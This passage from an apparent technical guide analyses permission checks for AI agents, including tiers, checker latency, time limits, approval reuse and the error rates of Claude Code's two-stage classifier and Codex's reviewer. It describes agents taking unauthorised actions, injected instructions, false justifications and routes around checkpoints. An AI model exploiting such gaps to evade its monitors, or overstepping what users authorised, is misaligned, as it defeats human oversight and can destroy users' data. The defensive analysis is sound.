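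The snapshot also doesn't show how many of the decisions were right. Nobody reviews the 928,000 sandboxed actions before they run, so even if only one in 100,000 did serious harm, that would be about nine harmful actions a day. The contents of the sandbox therefore matter as much as the quality of the reviewer, because an agent that works on copies and can't reach live credentials can't destroy much.

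### Allow rules that cover too much

Users can undo a careful set of tiers with one line in a settings file. Some Codex users, for example, wrote a rule that allows every Python command. Python can run any code it is given, so the rule lets even deletions and uploads run without a check.

Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands. 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had interpreter rules that allowed nearly as much. The share of users with an allow rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

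Auto mode ignores these broad rules, so the commands they cover go to the classifier. Narrow rules, such as one for running the project's tests, stay in force to save time, but even a narrow rule can let through a harmful option that its author didn't foresee. Anthropic offers a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier, which delays each one.

AWS recommends limiting each standing approval to one specific command, resource or pattern of inputs, letting reviewers revoke it, and never granting one for the riskiest operations. This is sound advice, but the usage figures suggest that many users won't follow it unless the product enforces it.

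Rules that match a command's wording fail more dangerously when they are meant to stop commands than when they are meant to allow them. A harmless command that an allow rule misses goes to a checker, which delays it by a few seconds. But if the agent phrases a risky command in a way that the human-approval rule doesn't match, no person sees it. A strict tier therefore needs a check on what the command does, or a limit in the target system.

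### File edits that change live systems

Claude Code is allowed to edit certain project files without a check, and some of these files control a running system. The system may act on a change before anyone reviews it. If it has already cancelled a job, restoring the file won't bring the job back.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests to cancel jobs, delete old branches, remove stored files or restart services, and made many of the requests deliberately vague. Each test environment recorded its jobs, services or stored objects in a file inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, it often edited that file directly.

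The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 93 of them (36.8%) were file edits that the classifier didn't check. Of those edits, 51 affected things the user hadn't authorised. The agent used file edits because that tool was available, not to evade the check.

The researchers built these environments to test ambiguous requests and used only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 36.8% is therefore not an estimate for everyday use, where most edits change ordinary source code. Unchecked edits also account for only 51 of the 115 unauthorised actions that got through; the classifier reviewed and allowed the other 64. The gap still affects any team that manages servers or data pipelines through project files, and those files belong in the same tier as the systems they control.

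### Harm spread over several small actions

Assessing each action separately can miss harm that adds up over many actions. If an agent may pay up to $100 without approval, it can make ten payments of $90, totaling $900, without triggering a check. Card networks set a daily cap in addition to the cap on each payment, and that works here too. Similarly, a rule against deleting 500 records at once should also apply to 500 single deletions.

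Model checkers may have a similar weakness. In tests by Ji and colleagues, the classifier system missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it covered a wide range of targets. They suggest that a command with many targets looks riskier, but caution that the mix of tasks explains part of the difference.

Caps don't help when the harm comes from a combination of different actions. An agent might read a confidential report, copy a paragraph into a local note and upload the note to a public site. Reading and copying are harmless while the text stays inside the company, and the upload looks routine to a checker with no record of where the text came from. The check should happen at the upload and use a record of what the agent has read. Claude Code's classifier applies this idea to code by checking changes before they run. It can block Claude from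 saving a change to the version history if the change would send secrets outside when run.

Splitting work among several agents creates the same problem. When one agent delegates a task to another, the second receives it as though it came from the user, so everything in it looks authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task before the second agent starts, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user wrote. ASD warns that errors in such chains are hard to trace because each agent makes only a small part of the decision.

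### Where the checkpoint sits and what it sees

A checker can stop only the actions that pass through it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and compares eight designs, one of which has no checkpoint. A basic gateway, which filters traffic between the agent and outside tool servers, reliably checks one route. The permission system in the agent's software checks five. A checkpoint in the kernel, the core of the operating system, could cover 13.

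A checkpoint in the kernel covers the most routes by which an agent can act, but it provides the least information about each action. It can detect that a program opened a file, but not which tool or session was responsible, and it also picks up programs unrelated to the agent. A gateway receives the full text of each request but covers few of the routes. Five routes bypass every design outside the kernel, even when those designs are combined. These routes generally involve something that acts later or indirectly, such as a program that keeps running after the command that started it has finished.

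Toyoda and colleagues tested their analysis with real products on only four of the 15 routes. The results matched the analysis on those routes, but placing a control in the kernel did not guarantee coverage. The kernel product they tested checked seven of 15 actions and missed eight, including all seven tool calls, because it watched only some kinds of event. The study measured only whether a control examined an action, so the control may still have made the wrong decision about an action it checked.

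A designer can close a route instead of checking it. In the same tests, a network block stopped direct connections that would have bypassed the gateway. If the agent has no credentials of its own and can reach live systems only through the checkpoint, most unchecked routes don't give it access to anything important.

Even when an action reaches the checkpoint, the reviewer may lack the facts needed to judge it. Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple reads. It normally doesn't receive tool outputs, which protects it from instructions planted in them. But if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job's number in a search or made it up. Anthropic has since given the classifier selected facts, such as whether a command would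 discard unsaved work. Codex's reviewer receives tool outputs and can look things up itself, so it has more facts but is also more exposed to hostile text.

Neither checker can apply a rule that nobody has written down. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), most of the actions the researchers labelled out of scope broke rules that the checkers had never received.

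### Sample tiers for an operations agent

The table below sorts the actions of an agent that maintains a company's servers, answers routine requests and pays small bills. "Model" means a classifier or reviewing agent, and "person" means human approval before the action runs. Any action the table doesn't list goes to the model. The table is looser than IMDA's guidance on small payments and routine messages, because these would otherwise fill the approval queue. The amounts are examples, and a company should set its own by what it can afford to lose.

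| Action | Main risk | Usual check | When a stricter check applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading logs, code and dashboards | A later step could leak the data | None | Model, if the data is confidential or includes credentials |
| Editing files in the project folder | Low, because version control keeps the old text | None before the edit; review before release | Same check as a production change, if a running system reads the file |
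| Running shell commands | Depends on the command and its target | None inside a sandbox that holds only copies; model elsewhere | Person, if the target is unclear or the command deletes data that has no backup |
| Sending messages outside the company | Nobody can recall them | Model, for routine replies to known contacts | Person, for new recipients, attachments or anything that commits the company |
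| Changing production systems | Many customers at once | Person; model only for restarting one service that the request names | Always a person for deleting data, backups or logs, or for granting access |
| Making payments | The money may be hard to recover | Model, up to $100 each and $500 a day in total, to known suppliers | Person, above either limit or if the bank details are new |

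## Giving each check a time limit

After using the tiers to decide which actions wait for a checker, the designer has to decide how long the system waits before it applies a fallback rule. This time limit depends on how long the agent's steps take without a check, how long the checker needs, and how much delay users will accept.

### How much a check slows a step

One step of an agent consists of a model call and any tool calls the model requests. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex for their daily work. The median time per step was 4.9 seconds for the model and 0.1 seconds for the tools. The averages were much higher, at 11.5 and 16.8 seconds, because a few tool calls ran for a very long time.

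The slowdown is the check time divided by the sum of the model time and the tool time. If a coding agent's model takes 5 seconds per step and its tool takes 1 second, a 0.6-second check lengthens the step from 6 seconds to 6.6, or 10%. *StepGuard* (2026) reports a measured check time of 0.6 seconds for a checker model that writes about 195 tokens (word fragments) per check. The average session in the *TraceLab* data had 101 tool calls, so checking every one would add about a minute.

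A voice agent has much less time, because callers notice even a one-second pause. If its steps take 0.8 seconds (also an assumed value), the same check slows it by 75%. To keep the slowdown within 10%, the check would have to finish in 80 milliseconds, which rules out any checker that writes an explanation. A slower check is still possible for a rare, important action such as a refund, if the agent tells the caller it is working on the request.

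Text-based customer service falls in between. *Held While Waiting* (Sreenivasa, 2026) reports that agents doing this work waited a median of 2.7 seconds for the model, and that 90% of steps took between 1.7 and 6.5 seconds. The 0.6-second check would add about 22% to the median wait.

Designers should measure their own agents, because published breakdowns of running time differ widely. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) attributes 71–98% of running time to the model on a set of benchmarks, but in the developers' real sessions, tools took more than half. It is better to compare a check's delay with the typical step than with the average one. A 0.6-second check adds only 2% to the average step of 28 seconds in those sessions, but that average is raised by long test runs, during which nobody would notice a check.

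If only some actions need a check, the average slowdown shrinks in proportion. In OpenAI's snapshot, 7.2% of Codex's actions went to the reviewer. At that rate, a five-second check would lengthen six-second steps by only 6% on average. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) calls its model checker, which takes 1.2 seconds per call, for only 3.1% of decisions. Fixed checks settle the rest, so the model adds only 0.07 seconds to the average run of two actions.

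### How long current checkers take

Rule engines, which compare an action with fixed lists and patterns, usually take at most a few milliseconds. *AgentWall* (2026) and *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) both report averages below 0.3 milliseconds. Storage and databases add time in a real product. In *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026), a permission check took one or two microseconds in a test program that kept everything in memory, but 1.3 milliseconds in the product.

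A model's delay depends heavily on how much it writes, because it reads its whole input in one parallel pass but writes its answer one token at a time. Sreenivasa found that each extra output token added about 19 milliseconds, while lengthening the input within the range of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens added no measurable delay. A checker that answers with a single token can therefore be very fast. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes one that easily meets its target of under 100 milliseconds for 90% of calls.

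A checker that returns only a verdict is faster, but a person who has to take over must work through the whole case again. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) compares two checkers on the same type of chip. Llama Guard 3, which answers only "safe" or "unsafe", took 0.15 seconds per step. The paper's own checker took 1.57 seconds because it also writes a reason and sometimes a question for the user.

A model can also take a while to read a long input on modest hardware. *Think Before You Act* (2026) compares a model that writes its verdict with a version of the same model that only assigns probabilities to fixed answers. The first used 4.0 seconds of chip time per request and the second used 2.7, so removing the writing saved only about a third of the time.

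| Checker | Measured delay | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, *AgentWall* | 0.2 ms on average | Nine test cases on one computer |
| Rules, *Autonomous Topology Mutation* | 0.1–0.3 ms on average; under 0.5 ms at the 99th percentile | 10,000 repetitions with a simulated model |
| Rules, *Persona-Execution Separation* | Medians of 1.3–6.3 ms | Real product; the slowest part writes a log entry to a database |
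| One-token classifier, *Persona Guardrail* | Median 19–25 ms; 57–61 ms at the 90th percentile | Model call only, without network delay; input capped at 4,096 tokens |
| Llama Guard 3, in *SAFETY SENTRY* | 0.15 s | One chip |
| Models that choose among fixed answers, *Think Before You Act* | 0.5, 1.2 and 2.7 s for three model sizes | Chip time with four requests at once |
| Model that writes text, *StepGuard* | 0.6 s | Every tool call checked |
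| Model as judge, *Agent-Sentry* | 1.2 s on average | Two chips |
| Model that writes a reason, *SAFETY SENTRY* | 1.57 s | One chip |
| Models that write a verdict, *Think Before You Act* | 4.0 and 6.1 s for two models | Chip time with four requests at once |

The table gives orders of magnitude and can't be used to rank the products, because the hardware and inputs differ. For example, the *StepGuard* checker writes more than twice as many tokens as the *SAFETY SENTRY* one in less than half the time. Some delays also come from the surrounding software. *Parallax* (2026) reports that a small classifier took 1.9 seconds, although classifiers of that type usually take 10 to 50 milliseconds. It attributes most of the delay to starting the program that runs the classifier.

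The table omits the two best-known automatic approval systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* mentions only a possible "small impact" on delay, and Trębacz and colleagues track the delay that Auto-review adds but give no figure. Users of either product would have to measure the delay themselves.

These figures also leave out the time after a block, when the agent has to think of another action and that action has to be checked. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), a checker that sends feedback to the agent raised the average step time from 1.9 to 7.0 seconds, and the largest added delay was 24 seconds. The gate in *Think Before You Act* limits this delay by allowing two revisions of a proposed change, after which the next proposal runs unchecked. That may be tolerable for a flight booking, but if an agent kept proposing to delete a database, the deletion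 would run on the third attempt.

### Choosing the limit from the slow cases

A checker's time limit should be based on its slow checks, while its average delay shows whether it is fast enough to use. *Parallax* also tested a larger model as a checker, which took 2.1 seconds at the median, 3.4 at the 95th percentile and 4.8 at the 99th. With a limit of 3.4 seconds, one check in 20 would end without an answer. A limit of five seconds would cut this to less than one in 100. If 7.2% of a coding agent's actions went to this checker, it would slow six-second steps by about 2.5% on average, which most users would accept.

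However, these percentiles come from only 73 checks, so the 99th depends on the slowest one or two. A designer should collect at least a thousand measurements, including some from busy hours, before basing a limit on the 99th percentile.

Rare delays matter because a session contains many checks. Suppose a session has 100 checks and one check in 100 takes ten seconds. The chance that all 100 are fast is 0.99 to the 100th power, or 37%, so 63% of sessions have at least one ten-second wait. For 95% of sessions to have none, no more than about one check in 2,000 could be slow.

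This calculation assumes that slow checks occur independently. In practice, an overloaded server delays many checks at once, so some users get several long waits in a row while others get none. Users who face these repeated waits are the most likely to switch the checker off.

Zhu and colleagues measured the overhead of each Codex tool call, meaning the time not spent running the tool itself, such as time spent on approvals and on starting a shell. The median was 0.13 seconds, but the 99th percentile was 10 seconds, and the slow calls raised the average to 1.1 seconds. They suspect that approvals, by a person or a model, cause many of the longest waits.

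A checker that looks up facts also has to wait for the services it queries. *SPORK* (2026) reports that tool calls on a web research benchmark had a median delay of 1.2 seconds but a 95th percentile of 70 seconds. A checker that queried services like these would need a separate time limit for each lookup, shorter than the limit for the whole check.

### Time limits inside other time limits

A lookup runs inside a check, the check delays a tool call, and the software that runs the agent waits for the tool call to finish. The lookup, the check and the tool call may each have their own time limit. An inner limit has to expire early enough for its fallback to run before the outer limit expires.

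Visa's patent application, *System, Method, and Computer Program Product for Dynamic Authorization Response Timeout*, works out time limits for card payments. One issuer with a ten-second limit answered too late on 0.336% of payments (64,486), mostly at around 11 seconds. Visa's stand-in rules had already decided these payments, and such rules refuse more payments than the issuer would. Two more seconds would have let the issuer decide many of them itself.

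The merchant's limit determines how much extra time Visa can give the issuer. In the application's example, the merchant's terminal cancels the sale after 120 seconds. Everything except the issuer's decision, such as carrying messages between the companies, takes up to ten seconds. The issuer's limit can therefore be at most 110 seconds, or its answer could arrive too late.

Customers don't want to wait that long, so the proposed system gives extra time only in some cases. When the normal limit expires, a model uses the issuer's past answers to predict how long the current one is likely to take. The system extends the limit only if the total wait stays below the merchant's limit, and if the extension also runs out, the stand-in rules decide. Visa may not know a terminal's limit, but it can estimate the limit from the reversal messages that terminals send when they time out.

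For an agent, the calculation must also leave time for the action itself. Suppose the software around the agent cancels a tool call after 30 seconds, the tool takes up to 20 seconds, and the stand-in rule and messages take one second. The check then has nine seconds. If it includes a lookup with a three-second limit, six seconds remain for the verdict.

If the designer gave the check 15 seconds instead, it could approve an action after 14 seconds, and the tool could still be running when the outer limit expired. The agent would receive an error and might try again, so a payment could go out twice. Outside services can leave even less time. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, for example, waits only one second for an external checker.

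OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal AI agents, uses nested time limits for certain requests from Codex. A person has 10 minutes to approve the request. The whole call gets 15 and a half minutes, which leaves time to prepare and apply the change, and the outermost timer allows another 30 seconds for the result to reach Codex. The model can't change the call's limit through the text it writes. This is a sensible precaution, because an agent that could shorten the limit might be able to force the system to use its fallback rule.

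### Ways to shorten the wait

The system can run checks in parallel if they don't need each other's results. Three checks of 0.6 seconds each take 1.8 seconds in sequence but only about 0.6 in parallel. Running them in parallel can use more computing, because in a sequence the system can skip the other checks if the first one blocks the action. The system also still has to wait for the slowest check, so if each check is slow once in 100 times, about three actions in 100 will be delayed.

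A check can sometimes save time by having a model answer many questions in one pass. The gate in *Think Before You Act* does this with 12 to 21 yes-or-no questions about an airline agent's proposed change, such as whether the user asked for the cancellation. Checking several tool calls at once helps less, because the coding agents that Zhu and colleagues observed made only 1.2 calls per step on average.

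Checking can also begin while the agent's model is still writing the tool call. At 19 milliseconds per token, the last 40 tokens take about 0.8 seconds. Once the tool's name and target appear, the checker can look up who owns the target and start reading the conversation. But it can't approve anything until the call is complete. A command to delete the folder "build" is harmless until the model adds a second folder, "customer-data". If the call turns out differently than expected, the early work is wasted.

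Most of a checker's input is the same from one check to the next. With prompt caching, a server stores the result of processing this repeated text and then processes only the new part. This works only if the repeated text comes first and stays identical, so the checker's instructions belong at the start and the proposed action at the end. *Persona Guardrail* relies on caching for its short delays. Anthropic gives both stages of its two-stage classifier the same input except for the final instruction, so nearly all of the second stage's prompt is already cached.

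Caches take up memory, and servers delete entries that nobody has used for a while. In the *TraceLab* data, the cache supplied 97.5% of the input when the agent continued after a tool result, but only 84.4% when it continued after a user's message, because people pause to read and think. A checker with a similar cache would often be slowest just after the user returns to the screen. Shortening the transcript it receives would make those checks faster.

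Duplicate requests help when one server is slow and others aren't. The checker in the opening section's example answers 90% of requests in half a second and the rest in eight seconds. If no answer has arrived after 0.6 seconds, the system could send a copy to another server and use whichever answer comes first. If slow answers are independent, 90% of the copies would return half a second later, 1.1 seconds after the original request. The average delay would fall from 1.25 seconds to 0.63, and the 95th percentile from eight seconds to 1.1, while the number of requests would rise by 10%.

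The benefit of sending a second copy of a slow request depends on how the delays are spread. The larger checker in *Parallax* typically takes 2.1 seconds to answer, so a copy sent after 3.4 seconds, its 95th percentile, would usually return 5.5 seconds after the original request was sent. By then, 99% of the original requests would have finished.

Duplicate checks can add delay when every server is busy. *JS²* (2026) shows that as the number of simultaneous requests grows, requests come to spend more time waiting in the queue than having their answers written. Extra copies would lengthen that queue, so the system should cap them and stop sending them under heavy load. It must also duplicate only the check, never the action.

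### Reusing an earlier approval

The quickest option, and the riskiest, is to skip a check because somebody has already approved the action. An approval to send one file to a colleague shouldn't cover another file or another recipient. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) shows that if an approval doesn't name the effect it permits, an attacker can use it for a different effect. A model that checks actions can make a similar mistake without an attacker. Anthropic found misses in which its classifier treated approval of an earlier, similar action as consent to a new one.

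The software should therefore store the exact action with the approval and, just before running an action, check that it matches the stored one. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) does this for agents that use a web browser. It records the recipient and amount the person approved, then inspects the outgoing request. If a web page has changed either one, the software stops the request and asks for approval again.

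Codex applies the same principle when a user overrules its reviewer. The user picks one action from a list of up to ten recent denials, and the approval covers one retry of that exact action in the same context. OpenAI still sends the retry through Auto-review, which is told that the user approved it but can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of block. This requires a second review, but it keeps the user's approval from becoming a standing permission.

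The same command text can do something different an hour later. For example, "run deploy.sh" executes whatever that file contains at the time. A stored approval should therefore cover the contents of any script, the folder and account in use, and the version of the safety policy, as well as the command's text. A change to any of them should cancel the approval.

This strictness means that reusing approvals saves much less time. Coding agents run the same test command repeatedly, but usually after editing the code it executes, so the old approval no longer applies. A sandbox is a better way to speed up those runs. Reuse helps more with repeated requests that only read data, such as checking a server's status.

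Approvals should also expire, even if nothing in the record has changed. A user who approved a restart at noon, when a service was idle, may not want another at six, when customers are using it. In OpenClaw, an approval expires when the run or tool call that requested it closes. For actions that are hard to undo, the safest rule is to let each approval be used only once.

The system can reuse blocks more freely than approvals, because wrongly repeating a block usually only causes a delay. If an agent submits exactly the same forbidden command again, the system can refuse it without calling the model. It should drop the stored block as soon as the user gives a new instruction, since that instruction may authorise the action.

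## A fast check followed by a slower one

Reasoning about an action takes seconds, and most actions that reach a checker are harmless. A two-stage check avoids most of this delay by having a fast checker examine every action and pass only the ones it flags to a slower, more careful one. Claude Code's auto mode works this way. Anthropic has published error rates for the fast stage and for the whole system, so readers can work out what each stage contributes.

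### The two stages in auto mode

Suppose Claude is about to run a shell command that deletes a folder. A classifier (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the March 2026 version) reads a record of the session and a set of rules, then answers with a single token, yes to block or no to allow. If the answer is no, the command runs. If it is yes, the model rereads the same text and reasons step by step, and its second answer determines whether the command is blocked.

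The rules come from a fixed template, but a company can change its list of trusted systems, block rules and exceptions. The classifier compares the action with the block rules, looks for an exception, and then decides whether the user authorised it. Anthropic explains that anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as an instruction.

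The fast stage's prompt ends with an instruction to "err on the side of blocking" and give no reasoning, while the slower stage's prompt ends with a request for careful reasoning. The server has already cached the rest of the prompt, so the slower stage's extra delay comes mainly from generating the reasoning. At the 19 milliseconds per token that Sreenivasa measured, 200 tokens of reasoning would take 3.8 seconds.

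The fast stage leans towards blocking because passing a harmful command is much worse than flagging a harmless one. If it flags a harmless command, the agent waits a few seconds while the reasoning stage clears it, but if it passes a harmful one, the command runs without further checks.

### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything Claude wrote to explain itself so that the classifier judges the action itself, because an agent can produce persuasive but false justifications, such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier".

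Anthropic also removes tool outputs from the classifier's input, to keep out planted instructions. Suppose Claude reads a file containing an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and Claude tries to do it. The classifier can block the action without access to the file, because the user never asked Claude to send passwords anywhere.

Anthropic compared this choice with two alternatives. When it added Claude's messages and the tool outputs, the classifier did worse on real cases of overeager behaviour. Anthropic suspects that a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's own framing more influence. When it gave the classifier only the tool calls, without the user's messages, the classifier missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

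The main drawback is that the classifier lacks facts, such as where the agent got a job's number. Anthropic reports that after it began supplying selected facts, including whether a code repository is public, the miss rate on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. This is a good compromise, because the classifier gets these facts without the web pages and files that might contain an attack.

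The agent itself still reads tool outputs, so Anthropic screens them separately. When an output looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the screening software adds a warning before the agent reads it. To succeed, an injection has to get past the screening, redirect the agent, and lead to an action that the classifier labels as authorised.

When a second agent finishes part of the work that Claude gave it, the classifier also reviews that agent's full list of actions, in case something the agent read took it over midway. A flag at this point adds a warning to the results but doesn't discard them.

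### Misses add up and false blocks shrink

Anthropic tested the system on three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents; 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards; and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised. The last column below is derived from Anthropic's results, not reported in them.

| Test set | Error | Fast stage alone | Both stages | Implied error of the reasoning stage on flagged actions |
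|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% | about 5% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% | about 11% |
| 1,000 synthetic leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% | about 4% |

A harmful action gets through if the fast stage misses it, or if the fast stage flags it and the reasoning stage clears it. Let m1 be the fast stage's miss rate, and let m2 be the share of flagged harmful actions that the reasoning stage clears. A harmful action is stopped only if both stages catch it, which happens with probability (1 − m1)(1 − m2). The combined miss rate is therefore

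1 − (1 − m1)(1 − m2).

On the overeager actions, m1 is 0.066 and the combined miss rate is 0.17, so m2 is 1 − 0.83 / 0.934, or about 0.11. Out of 100 overeager actions, the fast stage would miss about seven, and the reasoning stage would then clear about ten of the other 93.

The careful stage therefore causes more of the misses than the fast one. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the prompt, but found no change that did more good than harm.

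By contrast, an acceptable action is blocked only if both stages flag it, so the combined false-block rate is the fast stage's rate multiplied by the share of its wrong flags that the reasoning stage upholds. Here the combined rate is 0.4% and the fast stage's is 8.5%, so the reasoning stage upholds about 5% of the wrong flags and clears the other 95%. In general, a later stage that can only release actions reduces false blocks but can never reduce misses, so such a system can be safe only if the fast stage is tuned to miss very little.

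The 17% is also uncertain. It comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate for actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reads every request carefully. It advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

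### The average delay and the slow cases

Let t1 be the time the fast stage takes, t2 the time the reasoning stage takes, and f the share of actions that the fast stage flags. Every action waits t1, and a share f also waits t2, so the average delay is

t1 + f · t2.

Harmful actions are rare, so the fraction of actions that reach the reasoning stage, f, is close to the fast stage's false-block rate of 8.5%. Anthropic hasn't published its times, but if the fast stage takes half a second and the reasoning stage takes five seconds, the average delay is 0.5 + 0.085 × 5, or about 0.93 seconds. A checker that reasoned about every action would take five seconds.

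The fast stage doesn't improve the 95th percentile. Of 1,000 checks, 915 take half a second and 85 take 5.5 seconds. The 950th fastest is one of the 85, so the 95th percentile is 5.5 seconds, slightly longer than with the reasoning stage alone. This happens whenever the fast stage flags more than 5% of actions. The time limit for the whole check must allow for the reasoning stage, even if the average check is fast.

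*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a different task, choosing the better of two AI answers. Its fast judge, JEV, returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. When JEV's confidence is low, the question goes to GPT-6. In a live run on 510 pairs of answers, 46.5% went to GPT-6. The median delay was 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.10 for GPT-6 alone, but the 95th percentile fell only from 4.49 seconds to 4.26.

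The delay is shorter when measured over all of an agent's actions, because file reads and project edits usually skip the classifier. If 40% of actions reach the classifier and it flags 8.5% of those, 3.4% of all actions wait for the reasoning stage. The 95th percentile delay over all actions would then be half a second.

### False blocks and retries in a long session

Even at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a long session with 200 acceptable actions has a 55% chance of at least one false block, because the chance that all 200 pass is 0.996 to the 200th power, or 45%. The fast stage alone would wrongly block about 17 of the 200.

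This assumes that false blocks are independent. They probably cluster, because one unusual project can trigger the same mistake repeatedly. At Gusto, a payroll software company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a block, justified or not.

When an action is blocked, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way, so most false blocks lead to one retry rather than the end of the session. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code stops and asks the user, or ends the process if no user is present. Reaching 20 false blocks would take about 5,000 checked actions at a false-block rate of 0.4%, but only about 235 at the fast stage's 8.5%.

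Limits on retries also reduce misses, because each new attempt gives a harmful action another chance to get through. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. An agent that rewords the same request may succeed slightly less often, since the classifier is likely to block it for the same reason again. But with no limit on attempts, even a good classifier would eventually let a harmful action through.

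### Codex uses a sandbox and one reasoning reviewer

In Codex, a sandbox rather than a fast model reduces the number of slow checks. Only 7.2% of actions needed to leave the sandbox in OpenAI's snapshot. Those actions go to Auto-review, a Codex agent that ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting in April 2026.

Trębacz and colleagues separate the reviewer from the main agent because the main agent's goal is to finish the task, so it may treat approval as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. When the reviewer denies an action, it gives its reasons, and Codex must then find a materially safer method or ask the user. Codex may not pursue the same result by a workaround. It stops the turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews.

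Unlike Claude Code's classifier, the reviewer receives tool outputs and the agent's visible updates, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, according to OpenAI. The reviewer can look up missing facts but rarely does.

Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands the user hadn't authorized, but they don't say whether these extra inputs were responsible. In a July 2026 test commissioned by Anthropic, 5.83% of injection attacks succeeded against Codex with Auto-review and none succeeded against auto mode, but almost all the attacks failed against the latest Claude models even without a checker.

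Auto-review's results before its release were as follows:

- It approved 99.1% of requests that OpenAI's own users had approved in March 2026. The other 0.9% were not all mistakes, because users sometimes approve things they shouldn't.
- It denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations.
- It denied 99.3% of synthetic injection attacks that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When the team included destructive deletions and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%.
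- On a hard set of longer attacks, it would have denied at least one action in 96.1% of them. This is an easier standard than stopping the particular action that does the harm.

The team says the reviewer allowed most of the missed injection cases because it rated them as not serious enough, and that the team's researchers often agreed with that rating. Even so, the 90.2% matters more than the 99.3% to anyone worried about deleted data.

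Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions and auto mode missed 17%, but this doesn't show that Auto-review is better, because synthetic test cases may be easier to recognise. OpenAI generated its cases because its traffic contained few dangerous actions, while Anthropic's 52 came from real sessions.

### Checkers that can answer "uncertain"

Some systems let the fast checker allow an action, block it, or pass it to the slower checker as uncertain, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish an obvious danger from a doubtful case.

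Sending the slow checker only the actions the fast checker is unsure about changes both error rates. Suppose the fast checker allows 5% of harmful actions, blocks 65% and is unsure about the remaining 30%. If the slow checker allows 10% of the harmful actions it receives, the total miss rate is 5% + 0.3 × 10%, or 8%. In auto mode's design, the slow checker would receive all 95% that the fast checker didn't allow, and the total would be 5% + 0.95 × 10%, or 14.5%.

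The improvement also causes more false blocks. Suppose the same fast checker wrongly blocks 0.5% of acceptable actions and is unsure about another 6.5%, and the slow checker blocks 5% of the acceptable actions it receives. The false-block rate is then 0.5% + 0.065 × 5%, or about 0.8%, because the slow checker doesn't review outright blocks. In auto mode's design, the slow checker would review all 7%, so the rate would be 0.07 × 5%, or 0.35%. Outright blocks therefore suit actions that are almost never acceptable, such as deleting the user's home folder.

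*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checks tool calls at up to three levels. Rules first give each call a risk score from 0 to 1 (deleting a whole database scores 0.95). The system allows low-scoring calls, blocks high-scoring ones, and sends the rest to a model, which judges them safe, uncertain or unsafe. If the verdict is uncertain, another model call examines the agent's reasoning and the sources it has read to decide whether the request came from the user's wishes or from an injection. If more than 30% of the last 20 actions caused a violation, the system stops allowing calls based on the rules alone.

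With the simplest of the three agent designs, the full system reduced unsafe behaviour from 51% to 29% in simulated tasks, most of which included an attack. But a safety policy in the agent's prompt, with no checker, reduced it to 41%. The full system also filters inputs, restricts tools and undoes changes, so these figures don't show how much the three-way check contributed.

Unlike auto mode, the gate in *Think Before You Act* lets doubtful cases pass. For each requirement of an airline's policy, a model estimates the probability that a proposed booking change meets it. The gate counts the requirement as broken only if that probability is 5% or less.

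In the same experiment, GPT-4.1 completed 50% of the airline tasks without a gate, 57% with the model's questions alone, 68% with code that checked dates, amounts and similar facts, and 72% with both. These results come from a single run of 50 tasks, so small differences mean little, but they support checking whatever code can check before asking a model. Neither method helps if the right question is missing. Of 101 incorrect changes in a separate test set, 42 passed every question, because the questions covered the airline's policy and not what the customer had asked for.

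Passing uncertain cases to a slower checker works only if the fast checker is unsure about the cases it gets wrong. Li and colleagues found that this held for most of their tasks. With a threshold of 90% confidence, JEV passed on 31.5% of the held-out pairs, and these contained 85% of its errors. It was more often confidently wrong when the worse answer was written more elaborately. Agent checks may have the same problem, since an agent's explanation can be well written and wrong.

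The slow checker can't correct errors it shares with the fast one. On a benchmark of difficult questions, GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors and repeated the other 15. Li and colleagues did not test JEV on agent actions, where shared errors could be more or less common. Using the same model for both stages, as auto mode does, saves time through caching but probably makes shared errors more likely.

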